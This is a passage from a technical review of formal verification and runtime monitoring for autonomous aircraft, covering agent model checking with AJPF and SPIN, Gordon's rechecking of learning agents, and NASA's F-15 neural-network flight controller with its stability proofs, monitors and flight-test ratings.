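The agent satisfied the formula throughout. AJPF would have examined this sequence of inputs before the flight, since "no report" is one of the branches it follows. It would correctly have found no violation, because the formula does not refer to the other aircraft's position.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that their proofs cover what the agent tries to do given its beliefs, not what happens in the world. The proofs can show that the agent never chooses an action it believes will lead to something bad, but not that nothing bad will happen. The researchers defend this limit partly on the practical ground that nobody can model the real world exactly. They also compare the agent to a person, who we usually say acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option.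 And they think it is important to distinguish a machine that causes danger by accident from one that does so knowingly.

That distinction matters when investigators assign blame, but it does not make the collision any less likely. A proof about decisions removes one cause of accidents, and how much safer the aircraft becomes depends on how often its information is wrong. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report on the 2011 work by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, models a sensor that detects an approaching aircraft 95% of the time. It uses PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The aircraft turned right as required on only 87% of the paths through the model that included an approaching aircraft. The figure is probably lower than 95% because one flight can include several encounters, and a single miss breaks the rule for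 the whole flight. With three encounters, the chance of detecting every aircraft is 0.95³, or about 86%. Regulators may require that a single failure with catastrophic consequences occur no more than once in a billion flying hours.

The group argues that engineers must analyse the other layers separately. They can study the control layer mathematically and in simulation, test the hardware in real conditions, and then use logic to combine the results. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite would always stay on its set path, because a broken fuel line might push it off. But they could prove that if the agent believes the satellite has left the path, the agent will form an intention to return. Control engineers might separately prove that the return manoeuvre works. Together with evidence that the sensors will detect the departure, the two proofs would show that the satellite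 returns to its path.

This reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is only as reliable as its weakest assumption, which in the collision example is that the sensor detects every approaching aircraft. The proof about the agent cannot make that assumption more likely to be true.

### Adding distances, and an error that simulation missed

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) extended the method to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. For most of this work, the researchers assumed the sensors were always accurate.

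The group used the same formula for three collision-avoidance rules, including one that requires a commander to take "all possible measures". Under this formula, if the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually switch to its emergency-avoidance phase. The group considered this adequate because the Executive had no other way to avoid a collision. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that responded a minute too late would still satisfy the formula. The group mentions model checkers that can handle time limits as a possible improvement.

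One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, and a yes-or-no report from a sensor cannot show whether the aircraft obeys it. The group therefore added a simple physical model of two aircraft meeting head-on, with their positions, headings and speeds. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other.

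They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model had allowed the aircraft to change heading instantly. When the group gave it a realistic rate of turn, the distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. The rule held in both cases, but an error of that size would matter if the margin were smaller.

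The physical model also covered fewer situations because the intruder always came from straight ahead. When the agent received yes-or-no reports instead, the tool could try every possible input but could not check distances. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

The most useful result was the discovery of an error that flight simulation had missed. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. The simulated aircraft had always carried enough fuel, so the error never had any effect. AJPF found it in 5 minutes 41 seconds. After the group corrected the program, the complete check took almost two hours.

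That second check covered only 365 new states, far fewer than SPIN had searched in seconds for the Remote Agent. AJPF is slow because it runs the real agent program through an interpreter, which took about 1.7 billion instructions in this case. This avoids the need for a hand-written model, but that is an advantage only if the aircraft flies with the Gwendolen program. If a manufacturer has already written its agent in another language, someone still has to model it, and the model may be wrong.

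### When the agent learns after the check

The agents in these studies had fixed plans, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster list learning among the subjects they had not yet considered in detail. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory had already worked on one version of the problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which considers agents that change their own plans in service but must keep the properties their designers proved beforehand. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon proposed replacing this law with specific, testable properties such as "never delete a user's file". Repeating the whole check on board after every change might take too long in an emergency, so Gordon worked out which changes need no new check.

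In this work, a plan is a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition, which lists the actions that take the agent from one state to the next. The plan permits a certain set of action sequences, and a property holds if every sequence in the set satisfies it. For a single plan, Gordon's results are as follows:

| Change to the plan | "X never happens" | "Whenever X happens, Y eventually follows" |
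|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its condition | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move an action to another existing arrow from the same state, or stay in that state | Still holds | Needs a new check |
| Add an arrow or widen its condition | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

Deletion is safe because every sequence that remains was already in the original set. A lander whose transmitter breaks can drop the action "transmit" without any check. But a plan that permits nothing satisfies every property, so Gordon adds that the agent must make sure its plan is still useful.

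Moving an action to another existing arrow adds no new states or actions, so anything that was impossible before is still impossible. But it can create an endless loop. For example, a rover that must eventually deliver every sample it collects may keep collecting forever if it learns to stay in its collecting state.

When several agents learn separately, only deletion and narrowing remain safe for every property. Gordon's main example has a lander and two rovers, one of which carries samples to the lander. The carrier must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. In the original plans, the lander stops transmitting and prepares to receive at the same moment as the carrier gets ready to deliver. If the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state, the change looks harmless in its own plan, but the carrier can now deliver during a transmission.

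For the other changes, Gordon developed faster checks. If the property held before the change, any new violation must involve the altered part of the plan, so the search can start there instead of at the beginning. This works for properties about what must happen later, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", and for those that do not depend on order, but not for properties about what must have happened earlier, such as "a request came before every reply". Widening the condition on an existing arrow is especially quick to check because it permits new actions but makes no new states reachable, whereas adding an arrow may affect many parts of the plan.

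In Gordon's experiments, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than a full check. Some of the methods can raise false alarms, which may lead the agent to reject a harmless change, but they never let through a change that breaks the property.

Gordon's agents made one small change at a time to plans that fitted in a table, so an agent could identify which part to check again. A neural network has no such table, and changing one weight can alter its output for many inputs. The results are therefore useful for an agent that revises explicit plans, but they do not apply to a flight controller that learns by adjusting weights.

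### Later work, and NASA's ICAROUS

In 2012 Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, expressed sixty Rules of the Air in temporal logic, aiming to write them precisely rather than to check an aircraft against them. The Liverpool group also applied its tools to simulated search-and-rescue robots. It proved that if a robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The proof covers only the robot's beliefs, which could be wrong if its sensors missed a survivor buried under rubble.

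Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, checked the decision-making part of ICAROUS, prototype NASA software for unmanned aircraft. Like the Liverpool group, they concentrated on decisions and left out the details of flight. ICAROUS also includes methods, already verified separately, for avoiding other aircraft and staying out of forbidden areas. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote a SPIN model by hand, as the Ames researchers had done in 1997, rather than using an agent language or AJPF.

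They began with a known fault in ICAROUS, which should have started following its flight plan automatically after take-off but did not. The developers had added code to start the plan manually. The model showed that the software was waiting for a variable to change to "flight", but nothing ever changed it. Correcting this revealed another error, in which the software sent the same flight plan repeatedly. Once they had fixed that, SPIN found that when landing began, the software never ran the steps meant to close the flight plan. The fourth version of the model satisfied all three properties that had exposed these errors.

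Humphrey and Muñoz then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real software, which passed 43 of its 44 tests. The remaining test involved the component that monitors other air traffic, which they had left out of the model. Even this small model caused state explosion. SPIN could check that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints of a short flight plan in the right order, but it could not finish the same check for all the waypoints, even with much more memory.

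## A fighter jet with a learning controller: the proofs and monitors developed for it

In 2002, Mackall and colleagues counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight control failures in the previous 30 years, with more than 1,100 deaths. NASA tried to keep such aircraft flyable with its Intelligent Flight Control System, which uses neural networks that learn in flight how the damaged aircraft behaves.

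Gordon's shortcuts for rechecking an agent after it learns do not apply to neural networks, so the engineers on this project used runtime monitors and proofs that the learning would stay stable.

### Two designs for one F-15

NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists two NASA centres, Boeing, a research institute and two universities as partners. They used a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, extra control surfaces in front of the wings. Moving the canards changes the airflow over the wings, so the team could imitate wing damage without damaging the aircraft. One of the project's stated objectives was to develop ways to verify and validate learning software.

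The first-generation design described the aircraft by its stability and control derivatives. Each derivative gives the strength of one effect, such as how much the nose tends to pitch up for each degree that a tail surface moves. Damage changes these numbers, and the system tracked the changes in four steps:

1. A fixed network, trained on wind-tunnel data, supplied the derivatives of the intact aircraft for the current flight conditions.
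2. A separate program estimated the actual derivatives from the way the aircraft responded to its controls.
3. An online-learning network learned the differences between the two.
4. The controller used the corrected derivatives to recalculate its own settings ten times a second.

Suppose the fixed network gives the effect of a tail surface as 10 units per degree, but the aircraft's response indicates only 6. The learning network should learn a correction of −4 in those conditions, and the controller will then move the surface further to get the same response.

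The learning network was of a type called a Dynamic Cell Structure. It consists of nodes, each of which represents a region of the data. When a new data point x arrives, the network finds the nearest node, w, and moves it a little closer:

new w = old w + η(x − old w)

If the learning rate η is 0.1, a data point at 6 moves a node from 4 to 4.2. Neighbouring nodes also move, and the network can grow new nodes and remove links that are no longer used.

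In spring 1999 the project flew the fixed network and the controller 15 times, with no learning in flight. NASA planned to fly the learning network in 2003 and a second-generation design in 2004. The second-generation network receives the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion and adds a correction directly to the control commands, instead of estimating derivatives.

### What the 2002 guide asked of a fixed network

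Mackall and colleagues wrote a guide for the engineers who would have to check these networks. Most of it covers fixed networks, because an engineer can compare their outputs with known values.

The guide's rule of thumb is that a network with W weights and a permitted error of ε needs about W/ε training examples, so 50 weights and an error of 1% call for 5,000. The examples must also cover all the conditions in which the network will operate. The F-15's fixed network covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to Mach 1.6, but not the landing configuration. This omission was acceptable for an experiment at altitude, but the project's larger purpose was to land damaged aircraft.

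Engineers then test the network on values between the training examples. In the guide's sample data, the training set gives one derivative at sideslip angles of 0, 2 and 5 degrees, and the test set gives it at 1 and 3.5 degrees. The test values are the averages of their neighbours in the training set, so they were probably interpolated linearly from the same wind-tunnel measurements. Such a test can expose a network that swings wildly between the training points, but not a feature of the real airflow that the wind-tunnel data missed.

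The specification allowed a maximum error of 15% in any derivative and an average error below 5%. Engineers also had to double and halve three important derivatives and confirm that the simulated aircraft still flew acceptably. This check shows how much error the rest of the system can tolerate.

The guide requires a valid range for each output and describes clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The F-15 software also clipped the network's inputs. At 3,000 feet, for example, the network would receive an altitude of 5,000 feet and supply the derivatives for that height. Clipping prevents absurd outputs, but the limits can be wrong. The guide warns against assuming that altitude is never negative, since an aircraft in Death Valley may be below sea level.

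Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Johann Schumann, who wrote the guide's mathematical appendix, trained a small network on 656 points from a function with two flat areas and a steep slope between them. A function like this might occur near the speed of sound. The sensitivity was high on the slope, so engineers need more test points there. In the flat areas, a correct output at one point is good evidence that the outputs at nearby points are correct too, provided the function has no sudden jumps.

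The guide also discusses when to stop training. The usual criteria are a small enough error, a fixed number of steps, or a lack of further progress, and a network can meet any of them without having learned its task. One of the F-15 networks appeared to succeed after only 100 steps because its target outputs were so small that even bad answers brought the total squared error below the threshold of 0.001. For example, if 100 targets are all about 0.001, a network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of about 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold. Rescaling the targets before training avoids this problem.

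Mackall and colleagues state that the guide "does not provide a comprehensive discussion" of online learning. For the Dynamic Cell Structure, they suggest comparing different versions of the program, inspecting graphs of its output, testing each module and checking points along the boundaries between regions. These steps can find programming errors but cannot show what the network will have learned ten seconds after a failure.

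### Convergence, speed and stability

Convergence is one of the three properties that Jacklin and colleagues wanted engineers to demonstrate, and it can be difficult to achieve even in a simple problem. Schumann's appendix shows three algorithms searching for the lowest point of a smooth function with two variables and only one minimum. One algorithm reached the minimum, another slowed almost to a halt far from it, and the third suddenly took large steps in the wrong direction.

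A network in an aircraft has many variables, often more than the aircraft has independent ways to move, so many sets of weights may fit the same data. Some of them will give poor results when the flight conditions change. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to the control commands so that the aircraft's response gives the algorithm more to learn from. Jacklin and colleagues considered fixes of this kind very difficult to verify.

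Engineers can control how long learning takes by limiting the number of steps, and according to the guide, such a limit is essential for online learning. But the limit fixes the total time only if every step takes equally long. Schumann found that even a computer's standard sine function took much longer for some inputs than for others. When the limit stops the algorithm, someone must also check whether it had reached a minimum or just run out of steps. Jacklin and colleagues knew of no general way to guarantee convergence within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft.

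### A stability proof with one unknown

Mathematics gives the most help with stability. Consider an aircraft that should not be rolling but is, at a rate x. Damage has made it amplify its own roll by an unknown amount a, and u is the controller's command:

dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive and the controller does nothing, the roll rate grows exponentially. A controller that knew a could cancel the effect with the command u = −ax − kx, where k is a positive number chosen by the designer. That would leave dx/dt = −kx, and the roll would die away. Since the controller does not know a, it uses an estimate, â, and adjusts the estimate in flight:

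u = −âx − kx

dâ/dt = γx²

Here γ is the learning gain. The estimate rises for as long as the aircraft is rolling, so the controller pushes back harder and harder. Substituting the command into the equation for the aircraft gives

dx/dt = (a − â)x − kx

A suitable Lyapunov function combines the roll rate with the error in the estimate:

V = ½x² + (a − â)²/(2γ)

V is never negative. Since a is constant, V changes at the rate

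dV/dt = x(dx/dt) − (a − â)(dâ/dt)/γ

= (a − â)x² − kx² − (a − â)x²

= −kx²

The designer chose the learning rule so that the terms containing the unknown a cancel. V therefore never increases, so neither the roll rate nor the error in the estimate can grow without limit. The roll rate x must also die away. V starts at a finite value and falls at the rate kx², so if x stayed away from zero forever, V would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. Nor can x keep returning in ever-shorter spikes, because the equation limits how fast x changes.

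The estimate may still end up wrong. With a = 2, k = 1 and γ = 1, an initial roll rate of 1 degree per second and an initial estimate of zero, the roll rate rises to 1.41 degrees per second and then falls to zero. The estimate settles at 2.41 because the controller learns only while the aircraft is rolling. This controller would not pass the guide's checklist, which requires V to decrease everywhere except at the equilibrium. Here V stays constant whenever x is zero, however wrong the estimate is.

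With a learning gain of 0.01, the estimate ends at 2.005, much closer to the true value. But the controller learns so slowly that the roll rate climbs from 1 to 10 degrees per second over the first three seconds before falling. The proof applies to both controllers.

A designer might therefore want the highest possible gain, but the proof makes assumptions that hide the dangers of a high gain:

- The damage happens once, and a stays constant afterwards.
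- The equation for the aircraft is exactly right, and there are no gusts.
- The sensor measures the roll rate perfectly and without delay.
- The control surfaces carry out every command immediately, however large.

Sensor noise alone can cause trouble. Because x² is never negative, noise can only push the estimate upwards, so the controller reacts more and more strongly through the flight until the control surfaces can no longer keep up.

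A neural network brings a further difficulty, because it can only approximate the aircraft's behaviour. If the remaining error in the roll equation can be as large as ε, the proof guarantees only that

dV/dt ≤ −kx² + ε|x|

so V is certain to fall only while the roll rate is larger than ε/k. Below that level V may rise, and designers need extra rules to stop the weights from drifting. With such rules, they can usually prove that the error eventually stays within some bound. Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory gives neither the size of the bound nor the time needed to reach it. Even in the one-parameter example, the guaranteed limit on the roll rate depends on a, which nobody knows. With the low learning gain it is about 20 degrees per second, twice the peak that actually occurs.

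In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) proved that learning converges within a bounded time for several types of network, including the Dynamic Cell Structure. These proofs hold only for data whose pattern does not change. A failure in flight changes the pattern abruptly, so Yerramalla relied on monitoring for that situation.

### Bounded error and good flying

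Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. The slow-learning controller above satisfies its stability proof, but it lets a slight roll grow tenfold, so a pilot would be unlikely to rate it well. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues argue that engineers must assess separately how violently the aircraft lurches when the failure occurs and how well it responds to the pilot after the network has adapted. Engineers must also check for unwanted motion in other directions, such as a roll when the pilot only wants to raise the nose.

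In their simulations, the canards failed by responding too strongly, too weakly or in the wrong direction. The network noticeably reduced the lurch when the canards moved the wrong way, but made almost no difference when they responded too strongly. After one failure, even with the network fully trained, the aircraft pitched more slowly than before. Its damping, which suppresses oscillation, had fallen from 1.1 to 0.63, and the delay in its response had risen from 5 to 26 milliseconds. Gupta and colleagues did not consider this delay large, but delay matters because a pilot waiting for a late response may overcorrect and start an oscillation. A bound on the tracking error would not show how close the aircraft was to such an oscillation.

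### The Bayesian confidence tool

Because the proofs left so much open, researchers developed monitors to assess the learning as it happened. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a monitor that uses the second-generation network's weights and the history of its training data to calculate an error band around the network's output.

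The tool uses Bayesian statistics, which treat the weights as uncertain. If many different sets of weights would fit the data about equally well but would give different outputs, the band is wide. Gupta and Schumann assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, so the 95% band around an output y is

y ± 1.96σ

In the textbook form of this calculation, the variance is

σ² = σ₀² + gᵀA⁻¹g

where σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the data, g lists how strongly the output depends on each weight, and the matrix A measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. For an output of 3 and a σ of 0.5, the band runs from about 2 to 4.

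Gupta and Schumann simulated three flights in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. On the normal flight, the band widened a little and then narrowed as the network adapted. On the other two, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, and the band became much wider. One of these two flights came close to instability, which was visible in the large waves in the network's output and the great width of the band. When Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet, the band widened sharply at the failure and was much narrower during the pilot's later commands.

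The band therefore moved as it should, but neither paper sets a width at which the tool would raise an alarm. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the tool's output to start and stop the learning. A false alarm could then be very harmful, because the band is naturally widest just after a failure, and stopping the network then would leave the pilot without the help it was built to provide. A missed alarm would leave a bad correction acting on the controls.

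The published tests measured neither kind of error. They also did not measure how often the correct output lay inside the band, so they did not justify the 95% figure. A narrow band can also be misleading, because the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from a local minimum where learning has got stuck.

### The novelty detector

A group at West Virginia University developed a monitor for the data entering the first-generation learning network. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues based it on support vector data description in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. This method learns the boundary of normal data without needing examples of failures, which is useful because nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

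In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data. A new point z counts as novel if it lies further from the centre c than the radius R:

‖z − c‖² > R²

If the normal readings of one sensor are 2, 3 and 6, the centre is 4 and the radius is 2, so a reading of 7 is novel. But a reading of 4.5 passes, although no normal reading was close to it. To make the boundary follow the data more closely, Liu and colleagues measure the similarity of two points by

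K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²)

which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. The number s sets what counts as close. The test for a novel point becomes

1 − 2Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) > R²

The xᵢ are the normal data points, and the method calculates their weights αᵢ, which add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero, so only the points on the boundary affect the total. If a point resembles none of these, the middle term is small and the total is large.

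Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, or 800 data points, each combining sensor readings with errors in the derivatives. They then simulated two ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty measure rose after both failures, and it was higher for the aileron failure, which was the more serious.

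These results show that the detector responds to two large failures. Liu and colleagues don't report rates of false or missed alarms. The two test flights together included only ten seconds of normal flight. At 20 data points a second, a detector that wrongly flagged one normal point in a thousand would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce that number by moving the boundary outwards, but the detector will then miss more of the milder failures.

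The consequences of an error depend on what the system does with novel data. Liu and colleagues proposed using the detector as a filter in front of the network, but a jammed control surface and a faulty sensor both produce novel data. If the filter blocks data from the jammed surface, the network cannot adapt to the failure, and if it lets through data from the faulty sensor, the network learns to correct for damage that does not exist.

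Liu, Cukic and colleagues addressed this in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006) by accounting for how long the novelty lasts and how large it is. They report that the detector filtered out brief disturbances and detected failures in simulation. However, waiting to see whether a disturbance persists takes time, and a damaged aircraft may allow only a few seconds for learning.

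The detector also had to be fast enough to run in flight. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, split the data into parts and combined the results, which reduced the computing time from proportional to n³ to proportional to n^(3/2) log n for n data points. For 800 points, this is roughly two thousand times faster if the constant factors are similar.

### The stability monitor

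The West Virginia group's other monitor examines the inside of the learning network. It calculates four functions that compare distances between the network's nodes with distances in the incoming data. Liu and colleagues do not print the formulas, but a simple function of the same general kind is the average distance from each recent data point to its nearest node:

V = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − wᵢ‖

where wᵢ is the node nearest to xᵢ. Suppose the data have been close to 4, with a node there, and a failure moves them to 6. V jumps from about 0 to 2. If each learning step closes a tenth of the gap, V falls below 0.2 after 22 steps, or about one second at 20 steps a second.

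Liu and colleagues call their functions "Lyapunov-like". A true Lyapunov function never increases, but theirs jump whenever the data change. A jump indicates that the network no longer matches the data, and the decline that follows indicates that it is adapting.

In the simulations with the jammed stabilator and the broken aileron, the functions had no large spikes before the failure and spiked clearly when it occurred. After the stabilator jammed, they returned almost to zero within about 50 data points, or two and a half seconds. Recovery took longer with the broken aileron. Liu and colleagues treat the spikes as successful detections and leave it to an engineer to judge whether the recovery was fast enough.

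An alarm that responded to the spike alone would go off at every real failure. If it also switched off the network, the pilot would lose the network each time it was needed. A more useful alarm would sound when the functions fail to come down within a set time. Yerramalla's dissertation includes a method that could help set this limit by predicting, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again.

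Yerramalla also used ROC curves to measure the trade-off between false and missed alarms. An ROC curve plots the share of real problems detected against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. Engineers can use it to choose a threshold, provided the test disturbances resemble those that will occur in flight. But a monitor with a perfect curve could still miss a dangerous case, because a network can settle smoothly while learning from a faulty sensor's data.

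The monitor's four functions also had to yield a single judgement. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* describes how to combine them using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence from several sources. Mladenovski (2004), in *Information Fusion Schemes for Real Time Risk Assessment in Adaptive Control Systems*, similarly combined the outputs of several monitors into one measure of confidence. Pooling makes the result easier to read, but it adds little protection when all the monitors depend on the same faulty data.

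The stability monitor detects a sudden change at once when the network learns from each data point as it arrives. The 2006 paper by Liu, Cukic and colleagues explains that the monitor is no longer effective if the system first collects the data in a buffer. For buffered data they used a validity index, which estimates how far to trust each output and is low where the network has had little data or has learned poorly.

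### Later monitors and online learning

Researchers continued to develop both the controllers and the monitors. *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression* (Johnson, Mühlegg and Szukalski, 2015) describes a method that predicts what an adaptive controller's output should be and calculates the probability that the error lies within a preset interval. An engineer could set an alarm directly on that probability, which the earlier confidence tool did not provide. The paper demonstrates the method in an aircraft simulation. Support vector data description is still in use, and *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) covers it as one of the main ways to learn a boundary around normal data.

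Learning during operation remains less common than training a network beforehand. In *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, Elkins and Fahimi (2024) note that in many applications developers train deep networks offline and then deploy them, and propose using control theory to adapt such networks after deployment. *A Systems Theoretic Framework for Online Machine Learning with an Empirical Application* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, finds plenty of theory about online learning but almost no frameworks for designing and applying systems that use it.

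## The learning controller in flight: safety limits and test results, 2006 to 2009

NASA began flying the second-generation design in early 2006, with its neural networks learning during flight. The project had tried to prove the system stable with a Lyapunov function, but *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes the attempt as inconclusive. The team limited the commands that the networks could send to the aircraft, rather than relying on a proof or on the experimental monitors of the networks' learning.

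### The learning rule

The design starts from a reference model, a simple formula for how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. A conventional controller calculates the control-surface movements expected to produce this response and uses feedback to correct small errors. Three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add corrections when damage makes the errors larger than the conventional controller can handle well.

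These networks are much simpler than networks built from layers of neurons. The pitch network multiplies each of its seven inputs by a weight and adds the results. The inputs include the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the angle of attack and a constant. The engineers left out nonlinear terms so that the network would learn faster and they could analyse the effect of each weight separately.

The learning rule appears in a report by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. For a single weight it is

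dW/dt = −G(UB + L|U|W)

- W is the weight, and dW/dt is how fast it changes. The computer updated it every 0.0125 seconds.
- B is the input that the weight multiplies.
- U is the error signal, calculated from the gap between the desired and actual motion.
- G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
- L is a damping term, which pulls the weight back towards zero while there is an error.

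The controller subtracts the network's output from its own command, so a negative weight on a command makes that command stronger. Suppose the error is 2, the input is 0.5, G is 0.1, L is 0.5 and the weight starts at zero. The weight initially changes at −0.1 per second. If the error and the input stayed the same, the weight would change more and more slowly and stop at −1, where the two terms in the brackets cancel. In flight, the growing correction should shrink the error before the weight reaches −1.

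The engineers added two further restraints. A dead zone made the network ignore small errors, so that it would not constantly adapt to a healthy aircraft. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure and set the threshold at 120% of the largest error they observed. If healthy flight produced errors of up to 5, for example, the network would ignore anything below 6. They also limited every weight. The weight on the pitch command could not go below −0.5, so the network could strengthen that command by at most half.

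### A processor with no backup

The aircraft's flight control computers had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single separate processor. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this kept the hardware and software simple but left no backup. The worst case they considered was a hardover, a sustained wrong command that quickly drives a control surface away from its proper position. The pilots also required that switching the networks off never disturb level flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

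The first monitor had limits on quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded any of them, the monitor switched the network off and returned control to the conventional system. When the team simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

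The first monitor could act only after the aircraft had already moved too far. Its replacement, the floating limiter, checks the network's commands before they reach the control surfaces:

1. The limiter places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the network wants.
2. The window drifts slowly to centre itself on the command. The network can therefore build up a large correction gradually, as it must when a jammed surface puts the aircraft out of balance.
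3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter lets it move no faster than the window drifts. It also stops the learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command stays at the edge for too long, the limiter switches the network off. The time allowed was 0.1 seconds for pitch and 0.25 seconds for roll and yaw. A command outside a wider, fixed range switches the network off immediately.

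With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

The limiter's window had to drift at different speeds before and after a failure. Before a failure the network should be doing almost nothing, so the window could drift very slowly. For three seconds after a failure it had to drift much faster, and then it changed to a third speed. The engineers could choose these speeds separately for each type and size of failure because they decided which failure to introduce and when. On an aircraft with real damage, some other system would have to detect and identify the failure before the limiter could switch to the right settings.

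The limiter also restricts only how fast and how far a command moves. A wrong correction that builds up slowly can pass through it.

### A fault every half second

A hardover stresses an aircraft more in a hard turn than in level flight, so the team had to test hardovers at many points in each manoeuvre. It simulated the manoeuvres it planned to fly, including full rolls, 4 g turns and 3 g roll reversals. It ran each one repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

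In one set of simulations, a failure made the canards respond in the wrong direction. Without the floating limiter, a hardover then took the aircraft to 11 g and loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g.

The team did not fly any case in which a simulated hardover took any part of the structure above 80% of its design limit load. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. If the scripted stick movements seemed partly responsible for a load above 80%, however, the engineers repeated the simulation with recordings of a real pilot, and flew the case if the load was then 80% or less. This was reasonable because pilots, unlike a script, adjust to what the aircraft does, but it made the clearance depend on the pilot flying roughly as in the recording.

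The 2006 flights had a stricter limit. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the team flew only where it predicted loads of no more than 70%. Most loads in flight were below that figure, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%, so some predictions were too low. The ailerons were the safest place for such an error because their actuators were too weak to damage the structure.

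The team had wanted to run the loads model on board to switch the network off when a load became too high, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway, since they had to adjust its limits after comparing it with flight measurements.

By April 2009, the floating limiter had switched the network off 14 times. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, attributes the safety disengagements in the earlier flights to very aggressive flying. The disengagements show that the limiter worked in the air and could raise false alarms, but the evidence that it could contain a real hardover came from simulation.

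### Two pilots and a frozen tail surface

The main failure tested was a frozen left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one surface frozen, a pitch command produces only half the usual pitching force and makes the aircraft roll. Flight measurements showed that moving the stick forward or back caused more roll than pitch.

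The engineers froze the surface at trim, its normal position for level flight, and at 2 and 4 degrees from trim. Two of the project's pilots flew in formation with another jet at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They deliberately moved out of position, corrected back more and more aggressively, and then tried to hold position precisely.

They rated each stage on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which a lower number is better. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, or good handling, ratings from 4 to 6 as Level 2, and a rating of 7 falls into Level 3. The project's target was for adaptation to improve the failed aircraft by one whole level. The ratings for holding position were:

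| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in the ratings but concluded that the pitch response generally improved. The best evidence comes from Pilot A's flight with the surface frozen 2 degrees from trim. The aircraft responded faster to pitch commands, and the unwanted roll that came with them fell by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. But the 30% figure applies only to that case, and none of Pilot B's pitch ratings improved.

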